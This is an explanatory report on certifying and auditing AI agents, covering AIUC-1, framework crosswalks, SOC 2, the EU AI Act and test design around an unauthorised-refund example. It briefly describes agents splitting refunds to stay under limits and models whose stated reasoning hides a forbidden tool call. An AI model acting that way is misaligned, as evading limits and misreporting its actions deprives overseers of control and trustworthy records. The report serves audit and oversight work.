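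The refund is relevant to more than one of these. Before deployment, the retailer should limit the agent's tools and autonomy to what the task needs. It should then decide which actions a person has to approve, which could include refunds above a certain value. The technical part includes testing the agent before launch and monitoring it afterwards. Users also need to know what the agent may do and whom to contact when it goes wrong.

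Singapore's framework places most of the responsibility on the organisation that deploys the agent, and also calls for that organisation to settle duties with model developers and tool providers. AIUC-1 puts more of the work on the company seeking the certificate, which is often the seller. A retailer can therefore use Singapore's framework to decide how to run an agent, and AIUC-1 to find out what the vendor did before selling it.

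OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Each entry describes a threat, with examples and suggested defences. ASI02, on tool misuse, covers an agent that uses a legitimate tool unsafely but within its privileges. ASI03, on identity and privilege abuse, covers an agent that gains or inherits access it shouldn't have.

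The cause of the refund determines which entry applies. If the payment tool accepts any amount and the agent enters $5,000, the entry is ASI02. If the agent used a manager's credentials to get around a $50 limit, the entry is ASI03. The distinction is useful to engineers because they would fix the first problem by putting a limit inside the tool and the second by giving the agent separate credentials.

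The OWASP list is useful mainly for checking another framework for omissions. For instance, an auditor could compare it with the risk taxonomy that a company writes under AIUC-1's C001. The list isn't a control set, because it doesn't assign duties to the vendor or the retailer, specify evidence, or define a passing result. A vendor that claims to be "OWASP compliant" may mean only that it has considered the ten threats.

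The table shows where the refund falls in each framework.

| Framework | Organising axis | Where the $5,000 refund falls | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Kind of harm | D003, and B006 on agent privileges | The company seeking the certificate |
| AI Controls Matrix | Domain and role | AIS-11, with testing under AIS-10 | Each party, according to its role |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Family of security and privacy controls | AC-06, with AC-03 or SI-10 for the cap | The organisation running the system |
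| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management process, with an annex of controls | The company's risk assessment, then A.9.4, A.6.2.6 and A.6.2.8 | The organisation, through roles it assigns |
| Singapore's framework | Stages and responsibilities of deployment | Limits on tools and human approval | Mainly the deploying organisation |
| OWASP Top 10 | Type of threat | ASI02 or ASI03 | Nobody in particular |

### Crosswalks as relations between sets

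Companies that work with several frameworks use crosswalks, which are tables that match the items of one framework to those of another. With a good crosswalk, a vendor can collect a piece of evidence, such as an access log, once and use it for every framework that requires it. If the crosswalk matches items that actually differ, the vendor may believe it has met a requirement it hasn't started working on.

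The simplest crosswalk records only that two items are related. NIST described more precise methods in IR 8477, its 2024 guide to mapping standards and regulations. One of them treats each item as a set and names the relation between the two sets. For a certificate, the set can be the duties a company must carry out to meet the item. Five relations are then possible between items A and B.

| Relation of A to B | Meaning | What a company that meets A has done for B |
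|---|---|---|
| Equal | A and B contain the same duties | Met it |
| Subset | B contains all of A's duties and others | Met part of it |
| Superset | A contains all of B's duties and others | Met it |
| Overlapping | A and B share some duties, and each has others | Met part of it |
| None | A and B share no duties | Nothing |

Meeting A is enough to meet B in only two of the five cases. If A is a subset of B, a company that meets B also meets A, but one that meets only A still has work to do for B. A vendor that reads the table in the wrong direction will overstate what it has done.

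D003 and AC-06 overlap in that a company would restrict which tools the refund agent can use under both. Only AC-06 covers the access rights of human employees, while D003 includes caps on transactions and a log of tool calls. A crosswalk with a single "related" column would mark this pair the same way as two identical items.

Under IR 8477, the person making the map also records why two items match: similar wording, similar meaning, or similar results when carried out. Similar results matter most to an auditor, because two frameworks could both require "human approval" when one requires a person to approve each refund and the other requires a manager to approve the agent once, before launch.

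Mapping a large framework this way takes considerable work. The Secure Controls Framework is a catalogue that companies use as a common reference for many laws and standards. Its *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) AICPA 2017 Trust Services Criteria (TSC)* (2026) uses NIST's method to match the criteria behind SOC 2 to the catalogue, and runs to 30 pages.

Partial matches are common even between mature frameworks. *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, from the community project Open Security Architecture, estimates how well SP 800-53 covers each of 122 SOC 2 clauses. It rates coverage as full (85 percent or more) for 47 clauses, substantial for 22, partial for 35 and weak for 18. Average coverage is 65.5 percent. These are expert judgements, and another group might score the clauses differently. Every clause has some coverage, so a crosswalk that recorded only yes or no would show all 122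 as matched.

### Why partial matches cannot be chained

A company often has a crosswalk from framework A to B and another from B to C, but none from A to C. Joining the two works only for some relations. If A contains all of B's duties and B contains all of C's, then A contains all of C's. But if A only overlaps with B, and B only overlaps with C, A and C may have no duties in common.

Two controls that each overlap with a third may not overlap with each other. AIUC-1's D003 includes logging an agent's tool calls, and AIS-11 in the AI Controls Matrix, as it applies to customers, includes monitoring what agent-enabled tools do, so the two overlap. AIS-11 also includes training employees, so it overlaps with AT-02 in SP 800-53, which covers security training. A company that joined the two matches would link D003 to AT-02, even though neither security training nor restricting an agent's tool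 calls, such as one that issues a $5,000 refund, can substitute for the other.

A shared reference catalogue can cause the same error. Suppose a broad control says "manage access to payment systems". Capping an agent's refunds and closing former employees' accounts are both subsets of that control, so both match it, but they have no duty in common. When a company links two items through an intermediate one, false links become more common as the intermediate item gets broader.

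Coverage percentages don't solve the problem. Suppose items A, B and C each have ten duties, A covers six of B's, and B covers six of C's. A could then cover anywhere from 20 to 100 percent of C, so multiplying the two scores to get 36 percent isn't reliable. The lower limit is 20 percent because B has only ten duties, so at least two of the six that A covers must be among the six that B shares with C. The upper limit is 100 percent because all six could be the same, and A could also cover the four duties of C that B lacks. If each score were 50 percent, the lower limit would be zero.

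NIST's tools can derive a link between two documents through their links to a third. NIST treats these derived links as a starting point for comparison, not as authoritative. A company can likewise use them to find pairs of items worth reading side by side.

### Why a match does not show compliance

Even a direct and accurate match doesn't mean that a company has met the second item, because a crosswalk compares texts and an auditor still has to judge the company's system.

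Matched controls may apply to different parties. When a vendor logs its agent's tool calls under D003, the retailer still has to do its own monitoring under AIS-11. The vendor's logs may help, but only if the retailer can see them and someone reads them. Scope may also differ. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could cover a company's AI development in one office, while a team in another office built the agent on sale.

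A crosswalk can also match a requirement to an optional control that the company chose not to implement. AIUC-1's C007, on flagging high-risk outputs for human review, is a natural match for another framework's rule on human oversight, but it is optional. A crosswalk from AIUC-1 should therefore show which items are mandatory.

Mappings can also go out of date. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM to AIUC-1 Mapping* (2025) compares version 1.0 of the matrix with AIUC-1, and was open for review until December 28, 2025. The Alliance has since issued version 1.1 of the matrix. AIUC added A008 and B010 to its standard in 2026, so the mapping can't have covered them. B010 concerns agents that write code, so its omission is important for a coding assistant but matters little for a refund agent.

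The Alliance describes a modest purpose for the mapping, which is to identify gaps and overlaps and to help companies with an AIUC-1 certificate meet the requirements of the matrix. This is a sensible use of a crosswalk, because a vendor can use the overlaps to find evidence it may be able to reuse and the gaps to see what work remains.

Crosswalks would be easier to write if frameworks shared more terms. AIUC asked the Financial Stability Board for a minimum list of incident and near-miss types that would work across countries. If every framework classed the $5,000 refund as the same type of incident, reports from different banks and vendors would be easier to compare. A crosswalk would still have to match the frameworks' controls separately, since several controls can prevent one type of incident.

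### The joint offering from AICPA and AIUC

In October 2026, AICPA and AIUC tried a different way of connecting two frameworks by offering SOC 2 and AIUC-1 together. They described the result as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

The SOC 2 part concerns the controls around a service. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and a company may add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. For the refund agent, an accountant might examine who can log in to the vendor's servers, how the vendor approves software changes and how it responds to a breach. The AIUC-1 part covers risks specific to the agent, including hostile prompts, hallucinations and unsafe tool calls.

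An accountant signs the SOC 2 opinion, while AIUC issues the AIUC-1 certificate. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, notes that the people who apply the SOC 2 criteria are licensed, independent certified public accountants. One firm could do much of the work for both; Sensiba's practice, for example, already covers SOC 2. But an accountant's licence does not authorise its holder to issue AIUC-1 certificates, and AIUC's accreditation does not authorise its holder to sign SOC 2 opinions.

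A buyer should therefore look for both an accountant's opinion and a certificate, and compare what they cover. A SOC 2 report specifies exactly what it covers. For example, the *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, covers METR's description of one platform as of August 1, 2025 and the design of its controls. If a vendor's SOC 2 opinion covers its main cloud service and its AIUC-1 certificate covers an agent running elsewhere, both are valid, but the opinion does not cover the system the agent runs on.

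Combining AIUC-1 with SOC 2 could partly make up for AIUC-1's lack of a failure plan for wrong actions. SOC 2's processing integrity category covers whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised, so it applies directly to an error such as a $5,000 refund on a $50 order. But vendors can leave this category out, so a buyer would have good reason to insist on it for an agent that handles money.

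"Comprehensive" is therefore an overstatement unless the vendor has included the categories that suit its agent. The SOC 2 part may also change soon, because AICPA has proposed an update to the criteria and is taking comments until January 15, 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

### Standing under the EU AI Act

No certificate for AI agents gives its holder legal standing under the EU AI Act. Certification under AIUC-1 or ISO/IEC 42001 does not count as proof that a system complies with the Act, and neither does the joint offering with SOC 2.

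The Act does give legal effect to some standards, known as harmonised standards. European standards bodies write them at the European Commission's request, and they take effect once the Commission lists them in the EU's Official Journal. If a company follows a listed standard, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Neither AIUC-1, a private standard, nor ISO/IEC 42001, an international one, is a harmonised standard under the Act. The Act also recognises certificates from certain EU cybersecurity schemes, though only for its cybersecurity requirements.

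AIUC's accreditation also doesn't make an auditor a notified body, which is an organisation designated by a national authority to assess products under EU law. Most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists by purpose, such as recruitment and credit scoring, don't require a notified body. The provider assesses its own system and signs a declaration that it complies, and it remains responsible for that declaration whatever certificates it holds.

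The Act has no separate category for agents, so its requirements depend on the agent's purpose. An agent that refunds shoppers is unlikely to be high-risk, though its provider must generally ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk, with duties on risk management, data, records, human oversight, accuracy and security.

A vendor could still use its AIUC-1 test results and logs in the technical documentation that the Act requires for a high-risk system, but it has to check them against each legal duty separately. Under Article 14, for example, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it and, where appropriate, interrupt it. In AIUC-1, human review of high-risk outputs (C007) and ways for users to pause or stop the system (C009) are both optional. A recruitment agent could hold a certificate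 without either, but its provider would still have to build them to comply with the Act.

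## Evidence from documents, settings and records

Much of the evidence behind an AIUC-1 certificate comes from policies, contracts, configuration files and logs, which an auditor can review without running the agent. The company seeking the certificate produces most of these documents itself. Their value as evidence depends heavily on which agent they describe and how long the controls they document have been operating.

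### From scoping to certificate

The process begins with scoping, in which the company and its auditor choose which agentic system to assess. According to Schellman, the first AIUC-1 auditor, a company with many agents typically starts with those that have the most autonomy, the most sensitive data or the worst consequences if they fail. Schellman says the four steps that follow take most organisations about four to eight weeks.

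AIUC's staff start with a gap assessment. They gather the company's policies, technical documents and testing procedures, and look for requirements the company doesn't yet meet. They then help the company close the gaps by updating policies, changing working practices and adding technical safeguards. Next, AIUC runs the technical evaluation, which tests the agent for problems such as hallucinations, prompt injection and unsafe tool calls. The auditor then examines the evidence, judges whether the system conforms to the standard and writes a report. AIUC reviews the report and issues the certificate.

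Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* says that Sensiba collects the evidence with its client, identifies gaps and has the client address them before the technical tests. Schellman says it only assesses and never advises. This difference affects independence. In Schellman's version, AIUC helps to repair the controls and later decides whether to certify them, so only the auditor judges the repaired controls without having helped to repair them. In Sensiba's version, the auditor has also worked on the evidence before judging it. A buyer can ask the vendor who found each gap and who proposed the repair.

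Auditors also describe the audit differently. According to Sensiba, AIUC-1 requires the auditor to review code, configuration and logs from production, the live system that customers use. BSI, the British national standards body, describes its audit on its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* page as an operational controls audit covering governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Both descriptions may fit the same work. But a policy on refund limits is much weaker evidence than the code that enforces the limit, so it's worth finding out which the auditor read.

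AIUC accredits these firms in two stages. A firm is provisionally accredited during a witness audit, in which the accrediting body observes it carry out an assessment. Sensiba (2026) announced on November 4 that it had become fully accredited. The other firms it had named as AIUC-1 auditors were Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind.

Four to eight weeks is a short time to show that a control works. AIUC-1 calls for quarterly reviews of user access (B007), attack detection (B002) and internal decisions (E008). A company that introduces these reviews to close a gap will probably have held each one at most once by the audit. The auditor can confirm that the company has designed a review and perhaps that it held one, but not that it keeps holding them. A Type II SOC 2 report, which covers at least three months of operation, gives a customer more evidence. A company that has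 held the reviews for years can show much more evidence but gets the same certificate, so a buyer should check the audit report for the date each control began.

### How an agent's abilities decide which requirements apply

AIUC scopes an audit by the system's capabilities, architecture and deployment context, according to its submission to the Financial Stability Board. The early 2026 release added a questionnaire on the agent's capabilities, according to *AIUC-1*, an unofficial wiki entry on ai-era.pages.dev. Scoping by capability means a company doesn't have to build safeguards against things its agent can't do.

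AIUC keeps the rules on which requirements apply in its online registry. The wording of the July 2026 release already indicates which abilities matter:

| If the agent can... | Provisions that become relevant |
|---|---|
| Call tools | B006, D003 and D004, on unauthorised actions and unsafe tool calls |
| Write code | B010, on secure code, and the part of A008 that keeps passwords out of code |
| Log in to other services for its users | The part of A008 on storing credentials |
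| Draw on the data of several customers | A005, on keeping their data apart |
| Receive requests from outside the company | B004, on probing and scraping |
| Speak to people by voice | The part of E016 on telling callers that they are dealing with an AI |
| Produce images, video or documents | The part of E016 on labelling AI-made media |

An agent's architecture also affects what the assessor has to consider. If the agent delegates work to other agents, for example, the assessor has to decide whether to examine those as well.

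A wrong answer at this stage is hard to spot later. Suppose a vendor sells an assistant that answers managers' questions about sales figures. The vendor reports that the assistant doesn't write code, since managers see only sentences and charts. But the assistant writes and runs database queries to get the figures. Because of the vendor's answer, the audit leaves out B010, which covers safe database access in generated code. The final report will show no failed item for B010, so readers will have no reason to ask about it.

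The auditor can catch this kind of error by checking the questionnaire against the agent's actual tools, permissions and logs. Every tool in the configuration should correspond to an ability the vendor declared. The same check is useful whenever the agent changes, because adding a voice feature after the audit, for example, makes additional provisions apply.

### Who decides what counts as the agent

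In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser objects that the vendor decides what counts as an agent, which agent to certify, and which tools, data flows and deployment context are in scope. He warns that a scope as vague as "the agent" usually means the certificate doesn't cover what the buyer will use.

Suppose a vendor sells a support agent in two editions. The basic edition looks up orders, and the premium edition also issues refunds. The vendor certifies the basic edition and puts the certificate on its home page. Even if every statement in the audit report were true, a retailer that buys the premium edition would have no evidence about how the agent handles refunds.

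In July 2026, AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that an assessment should define the complete system. It said the boundary may include the parts of the agentic system, down to the model version, tools and permissions, as well as monitoring, recovery, outside suppliers, and limits on money, time and volume. AIUC recommended that the assessment record identify the configuration in scope, the version of the criteria, the date and extent of the tests, and any open findings.

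The guidance deals well with vagueness, because a vendor that followed it would have to specify what it was submitting rather than just call it "the agent". In the example, the list of tools would show that the certified edition has no refund tool, and the retailer could see the mismatch in a minute.

The list does less to limit the vendor's discretion. AIUC wrote it for banks assessing their own deployments, and said the boundary "may include" these items, depending on the use. The requirements and controls in the July release contain no equivalent list. The vendor also chooses which agent to submit. Schellman's advice to start with the riskiest agents describes common practice, and a vendor can start with its safest.

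A vendor can properly choose what to certify, just as makers of other products do and as a company chooses which of its services a SOC 2 report covers. But buyers need to be able to tell what the vendor chose. A public statement with every certificate, listing the edition, model version, tools and permissions it covers, would meet most of Zeltser's objection and still leave the choice to the vendor. Until AIUC requires one, buyers have to ask for those details and compare them with the product in the contract.

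### Four kinds of evidence

The early 2026 release also labelled the evidence as legal, operational, technical or third-party, according to ai-era.pages.dev. The labels identify where evidence comes from, but an auditor also has to judge what it can show, which varies even within one label.

A001, which covers how the company uses customers' data, calls for legal evidence. Aguardic advises companies that they need terms of service, data processing agreements and privacy policies for this, and a lawyer to write them. These documents show what the company intends and has promised, and give customers something to enforce, but they don't show that the company keeps its promises. A001 therefore also calls for technical controls on retention and deletion. If the company promises in its privacy policy to delete chats after 30 days, the auditor can check the settings of the program that deletes them,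 and then search for any older chats.

E004, on approving changes to the system, is a good example of operational evidence. The company provides a policy listing the changes that need approval, along with records of the approvals. It is better for the auditor to pick changes that went live from the software's version history and look for the approval of each than to start from the file of approvals, which contains only approved changes.

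The label "operational" can mislead because it refers to the company's processes, not to operating effectiveness. A change policy that a manager signed yesterday is operational evidence, but it doesn't show how the control operates.

D003, on unsafe tool calls, is the clearest example of technical evidence. For an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund, AIUC lists the configuration that authorises and validates tool calls (D003.1), the limits on transactions (D003.2) and the records of tool calls (D003.3). The configuration and limits show the control's design, and they are stronger evidence than a policy because they directly determine what the agent can do. But a setting is evidence only for the copy of the system that the auditor saw, at the time they saw it. A screenshot from a test copy doesn't show whether the live system has the same limit.

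Tool-call records show how a control operated in practice, but a log with no violations can have several explanations. Suppose the refund limit is $50 and the log contains no refund above it. The limit may have blocked larger refunds, the agent may never have attempted one, or the log may have missed some. Entries for blocked attempts would support the first explanation. To rule out the third, the auditor can compare the log with the payment provider's ledger, where any refund missing from the log would still appear.

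D004, which covers outside tests of tool calls, requires third-party evidence. An outside tester's report can show how the agent responds when someone tries to make it misbehave. A policy or a log with no incidents can't show this. Aguardic counts six such requirements, calls them the most expensive part of compliance, and advises companies to hire Schellman or a similar external firm. But AIUC both issues the certificate and runs the recurring tests, so "third-party" means independent of the vendor, not of the certificate's issuer.

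These kinds of evidence are most informative when an auditor compares them. If the policy limits refunds to $50, but the configuration allows $500 and the log shows several refunds of $300, an auditor who compares all three will see that the company isn't enforcing its own rule. Checking only that each one exists would miss the problem.

### Evidence inherited from the model's developer

F001, on misuse for cyber attacks, and F002, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, rest mainly on the model developer's test results, which the certified company didn't produce.

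There are good reasons for this. Testing a model directly is the best way to find out what it can do, and its developer can bring in weapons specialists and keep the results secure. A start-up that sells a support agent has no such specialists, and it probably shouldn't collect questions and answers about pathogens.

A finding by the developer that the model lacks a dangerous ability carries over fairly well to the deployed agent, although the tools and documents that a company adds may supply some of what the model lacks. A finding that the model refuses dangerous requests carries over poorly, as the tests by Gupta and colleagues suggest. Their prompts came from fields such as finance and healthcare, so the result may differ for weapons or hacking, but it is reason enough not to assume that the model will still refuse once deployed.

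Consider a coding agent that can run commands and reach the internet. The developer reports that the underlying model refuses to write malware. That leaves several questions about the deployed agent:

- whether the vendor's system prompt weakens the refusals
- whether the agent can connect to computers outside its workspace
- whether the vendor's filters catch an attack that a user has split into innocent-looking steps
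- whether anyone at the vendor would notice

The vendor controls all of these and can test them without a weapons laboratory. It could send the agent requests that the model refuses in plain chat and see whether the agent still refuses with its tools switched on. A tester can check for a refusal without knowing the dangerous answer, so this works for F002 as well. The vendor could also instruct the agent to contact a forbidden address and check that the connection fails. The outside attacks under B001 may cover some of this, but they depend on a list of risks that the vendor draws up.

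The developer's report may also describe a different model from the one the agent uses. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a company's own examples, and safety settings can both change how readily a model refuses requests. AIUC counts a change to either as a possible material change. Developers also replace models. AIUC recommended to the Financial Stability Board that the evidence for high-risk uses include suppliers' duties to give notice of changes, but AIUC's own requirement on vetting model suppliers, E006, doesn't mention such notice. An auditor should at least check that the version in the developer's report matches the one in the agent's configuration.

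AIUC thinks assessing the model alone isn't enough, and that objection applies equally to a vendor that meets F001 by filing the developer's results.

Companies also inherit legal protection from model providers. Under A007, "Prevent IP violations", a company should document these protections, such as a promise to cover the cost of copyright claims, and AIUC accepts that they may be the main safeguard. Such a promise covers costs after an infringement but does not prevent one. It still has some value as evidence because the company can enforce it as a contract, provided that the company has met its conditions. A test result gives the company no comparable claim on the developer if the agent behaves differently once deployed.

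Buyers would benefit from seeing which safeguards belong to the developer and which to the vendor. E017 includes a document that divides security responsibilities between the platform and the company deploying the agent, but it is optional.

### Records of actions and stated reasoning

When an agent does something wrong, investigators may have a record of its actions, such as its tool calls, and the model's chain of thought, which is the text it generates while working through a task. The chain of thought often reads like an explanation.

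The Financial Stability Board's draft guidance for banks recommended logging this reasoning in several places, although one of its annexes noted that the reasoning a model displays may not reflect the steps it used. AIUC cited that observation and argued that word-for-word reasoning can give false assurance about how an action came about, and that storing it creates risks for privacy, security, legal privilege and trade secrets. It recommended relying instead on execution records, which cover inputs and outputs, retrieved documents, tool calls with their parameters and results, the identities and permissions the agent used, the outcomes of automatic policy checks, human approvals and overrides, and the consequences of each action. AIUC would keep the model's own summaries only as unverified explanations.

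Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment supports part of this argument, since models sometimes attempted the forbidden call and then refused the request in their final message. But the final message is separate from the chain of thought, which might have mentioned the attempt openly before the call, so the result is only indirect evidence that stated reasoning is unfaithful.

AIUC does not report how often a model's reasoning differs from the process behind its actions, but the possibility is reason enough for an auditor to give the record of tool calls priority over the model's explanation. A false explanation can be as fluent as a true one, and an auditor can't tell them apart from the text alone. Tool calls can be checked against another system. For example, if the agent's log shows a $40 refund at 10:15, the payment provider's records should show it too.

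Stated reasoning is still worth keeping as a source of leads. Suppose an agent with a $50 limit per refund issues three $40 refunds to a customer who is owed nothing. Because each is within the limit, a reviewer might take them for separate claims. If the chain of thought includes a plan to split $120 into three parts to stay under the limit, the investigator knows what to look for and can confirm it from the order history. If it describes three honest claims instead, the investigator should still find those claims before clearing the agent. AIUC's standard allows for this use, since E015 lists reasoning traces among the things a company may log.

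Execution records also have gaps, partly because E015 makes the most detailed ones optional. If a company logs a tool call without its parameters, an investigator might learn that the agent used the refund tool at 10:15 but not that it entered $5,000.

Protection against tampering is also optional. E015 suggests preventing anyone from changing or deleting records, and making missing or reordered entries detectable. The company whose agent failed usually holds the log, so unless another party has its own copy, an auditor can't easily tell an uneventful month from one in which someone removed unfavorable entries.

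Hardware can make such records harder to fake. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open software projects, introduced TRACE, an open standard for hardware-attested evidence from running agents (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*). In hardware attestation generally, a secure chip signs a statement about the software running on a machine, and an outsider can verify the signature without trusting the machine's owner. This can give an auditor better grounds to believe that a record came from the approved version of an agent, but it can't establish that the agent's action was right. An auditor would still have to compare an authentic record of a $5,000 refund with the $50 order to find the error.

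## Evidence from tests of the agent

A log covers only the situations that arose. A tester can create the missing ones, such as a customer demanding a $5,000 refund from a refund agent on a $50 order. The tester usually works in a copy of the system, where a wrong refund loses no money, and compares the agent's response with a result set beforehand.

### How an assessor turns a control into a test

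AIUC-1's control D003.1, on authorising and validating tool calls, leaves open which requests a tester should send, how many, and what counts as failing. Those choices make up a framework's assessment layer, which links each control to concrete evaluations and to a rule for pass or fail. An assessor can work through it in nine steps:

1. Take one control and the risk behind it.
2. State the behaviour the control should produce, in terms someone can observe. "Handles refunds responsibly" is too vague, while "never refunds more than the customer paid" can be checked.
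3. Choose scenarios that give the agent a chance to go wrong.
4. Define a failure.
5. Fix the acceptance criterion.
6. Run the scenarios on the configuration that customers will use, with the same prompt, tools and permissions.
7. Score each run.
8. Repair whatever caused the failures.
9. Retest.

A pilot test of a chatbot that answers questions about road rules illustrates the third step. According to AI Verify Foundation (2025), a Singapore body that promotes AI testing, the testers began with a list of risks, such as answers that contradict the official rules. They then wrote three sets of inputs. The first contained questions that the chatbot's source document answers directly, to test performance under ideal conditions. The second contained questions about driving that went beyond the document, and the third contained deliberate attacks. A chatbot could do well on the first set and badly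 on the second, and a single average over all three would hide that difference.

The testers also listed false refusals as a risk. This risk is easy to overlook in a safety test, because an agent that refuses every request never does anything forbidden.

Defining a failure is harder for an agent than for a chatbot. If an agent tries to issue a $5,000 refund and the payment system blocks it, the model has failed but the safeguard has worked. An assessor should count attempts and completed actions separately to measure how much the system depends on its safeguards and check whether they held.

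Retesting is unreliable when the assessor repeats only the scenarios that failed, because the developer has seen them by then and may have fixed the agent's responses to those particular requests without fixing the cause. Passing new scenarios that test the same weakness is better evidence of a repair.

### The unauthorised refund, worked through

AIUC gave the Financial Stability Board a hypothetical example that starts with a risk and ends with a decision. The risk is that an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. The objective is that the agent uses only approved tools, within the limits set for its identity and task. AIUC's example has no numbers, so the amounts and results below are illustrative.

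The auditor starts with the settings and logs:

| Control | What the auditor finds (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| D003.1, authorisation and validation of tool calls | The agent can look up orders and issue refunds. Software checks each refund against the price of the order. |
| D003.2, rate or transaction limits | $50 per refund and $500 per day |
| D003.3, tool-call records | A log of every call, including blocked ones |
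| D003.4, human approval (supplemental) | A manager approves any refund over $30 |

Everything looks in order at this point. An auditor who stopped here would report four working controls.

D004.1 adds the independent test. In AIUC's example, the testers attempt all three kinds of unsafe tool call that D004 lists. The table adds a fourth group of legitimate refund requests to catch an agent that would otherwise pass by refusing every refund.

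| What the testers try (illustrative) | Trials | Acceptance criterion | First run | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised refunds | 300 | None completed | 4 completed | None in 300 new trials |
| Access to restricted data | 150 | None disclosed | None | Not repeated |
| Decisions outside its scope | 150 | None carried out | None | Not repeated |
| Legitimate refunds | 200 | At least 190 paid correctly | 196 | 193 |

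In all four failures, the agent refunded a $25 order twice. Each refund was within the $50 limit, below the $30 threshold for approval and no larger than the order. The software compared each refund with the order's price but never added up earlier refunds on the same order. The settings worked as written, but the rule was wrong. An auditor reading the configuration could easily miss this error, because a missing check is hard to notice.

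The vendor changes the validation so that it uses the total refunded. The testers then repeat the trials for both unauthorised and legitimate refunds, because a stricter rule might block refunds to customers who are owed money. They skip the other two groups of trials, assuming that the change doesn't affect data access or scope, which the vendor would have to demonstrate.

The test also provides evidence about the log. The testers know what they attempted, so they can check that each blocked call has an entry under D003.3, and any missing entry is a fault. Testing human approval requires a separate exercise, in which someone puts improper refunds in the manager's queue and counts how many the manager approves.

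AIUC's example ends with the institution's decision. To support that decision, the report records the acceptance criteria, the findings, the repair and retest, the remaining risk, any conditions on approval, and the threshold at which monitoring should raise an alarm.

As explained below, 300 trials without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1 percent. If 200 people a month try to get an improper refund, and their attempts resemble the ones in the test, up to two might succeed. Each could get at most $30 without a manager's approval, so the expected loss is no more than $60 a month, which most retailers would accept. If the retailer raised both the cap and the approval threshold to $5,000, the same test result would be consistent with an expected loss of up to $10,000 a month. A low cap lets an institution rely on fairly weak statistical evidence, and this may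 be the best argument for D003.2.

### COMPL-AI and the catalogue that followed

Every framework needs an assessment layer, but many come without one. LatticeFlow AI, a Swiss company that sells software for testing AI, has been trying to supply the missing layers since 2024. In October of that year, it released COMPL-AI with the university ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT.

COMPL-AI matched the requirements of the EU AI Act to specific benchmarks for language models and combined the results into an overall score, according to *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Under technical robustness, for instance, it tested whether a model gives consistent answers when the wording of a prompt changes slightly. COMPL-AI's creators didn't propose a threshold for compliance, so a developer could learn that its model scored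 higher than a competitor's but not whether either was good enough. LatticeFlow also had no legal standing to interpret the Act.

In early results, INSAIT reported that most models did well on harmful and toxic content, but that copyright and user privacy were hard to benchmark. LatticeFlow AI later reported that smaller models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek also did well on toxicity but had gaps in cybersecurity and bias. Developers had been working to reduce toxicity for years, and it is also among the easier risks to test because the evidence is in the text a model produces.

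COMPL-AI also tested only the underlying models, not the products built on them. AI Atlas, the public catalogue that LatticeFlow AI (2026) launched on April 30, comes closer to testing products because it has separate mappings for particular uses. By July it covered more than 40 frameworks.

One of these mappings, LatticeFlow AI's *EU AI Act / Article 15*, applies the Act's rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to systems that screen job applicants. It divides the article into eight controls and links six of them to tests. LatticeFlow AI ran its Article 15 tests on JobFit, a PastaHR product.

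LatticeFlow AI's *Candidate Screening Accuracy* describes one of the tests in full. Each case has one job requirement, an applicant's documents and a label from a human annotator, such as "match" or "no match". The test compares the system's prediction with that label. Besides overall accuracy, it measures how often the system was harsher than the annotator and how often it was more generous. This distinction is sensible because a system that is right 90 percent of the time could make all its errors by rejecting qualified people, which harms applicants, or by advancing unqualified ones, which does not.

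The page explains what various scores mean. For example, it describes an accuracy of 0.75 as "broadly reliable" but with meaningful errors. Like COMPL-AI, it doesn't set a pass mark, so the company or its auditor still has to decide whether a 10 percent rate of unfair rejections is acceptable.

One of LatticeFlow's matches between a control and its tests is also doubtful. For the control on consistent performance across the system's life cycle, LatticeFlow uses a test for bias and a test of whether small changes to an applicant's data change the result. Both can be run in an afternoon, so they could show consistency over the life cycle only if the company repeated them throughout it. A buyer who sees a pass for this control should ask for the dates of the tests.

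### Tests that serve several controls, and controls without tests

Tests and controls rarely match one to one. NIST's data format for crosswalks allows for similar mismatches between frameworks, since a control in one can link to one, several or no controls in another.

The best public example for agents is LatticeFlow AI's *OWASP / Agentic Top 10*, which breaks OWASP's ten threats into 41 controls and maps them to checks for agents built on Anthropic's managed agent service. Its entries link 14 different checks to 19 controls, with 26 links in total. One check, on human approval, is linked to five controls under threats as different as hijacked goals and cascading failures. The control on running code in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the code can reach, has four checks.

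The remaining 22 controls, including all four on communication between agents, have no check. When LatticeFlow AI launched the catalogue, it said that it mapped every requirement to an executable evaluation, but this is not yet true of the controls for agents.

An agent that passes the check on human approval gets credit towards five controls, but these aren't independent results, as with the server list shared by B006 and D003. A control with several checks needs a rule for combining them. If there are four checks, requiring all four to pass is safer than averaging them, because three good settings could make up for an open network connection that an attacker would use.

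Most of the 14 checks read settings without running the agent. LatticeFlow AI's *Human Approval for High-Risk Actions (Claude Managed Agent)*, which is close to AIUC-1's D003.4, retrieves the list of tools and scores the agent 1 if every enabled tool requires a person's approval and 0 if any doesn't. It ignores tools that the operator has exempted. If the retailer exempts its refund tool, the agent can still score 1 while paying refunds without asking anyone. An auditor therefore has to read the list of exemptions along with the score.

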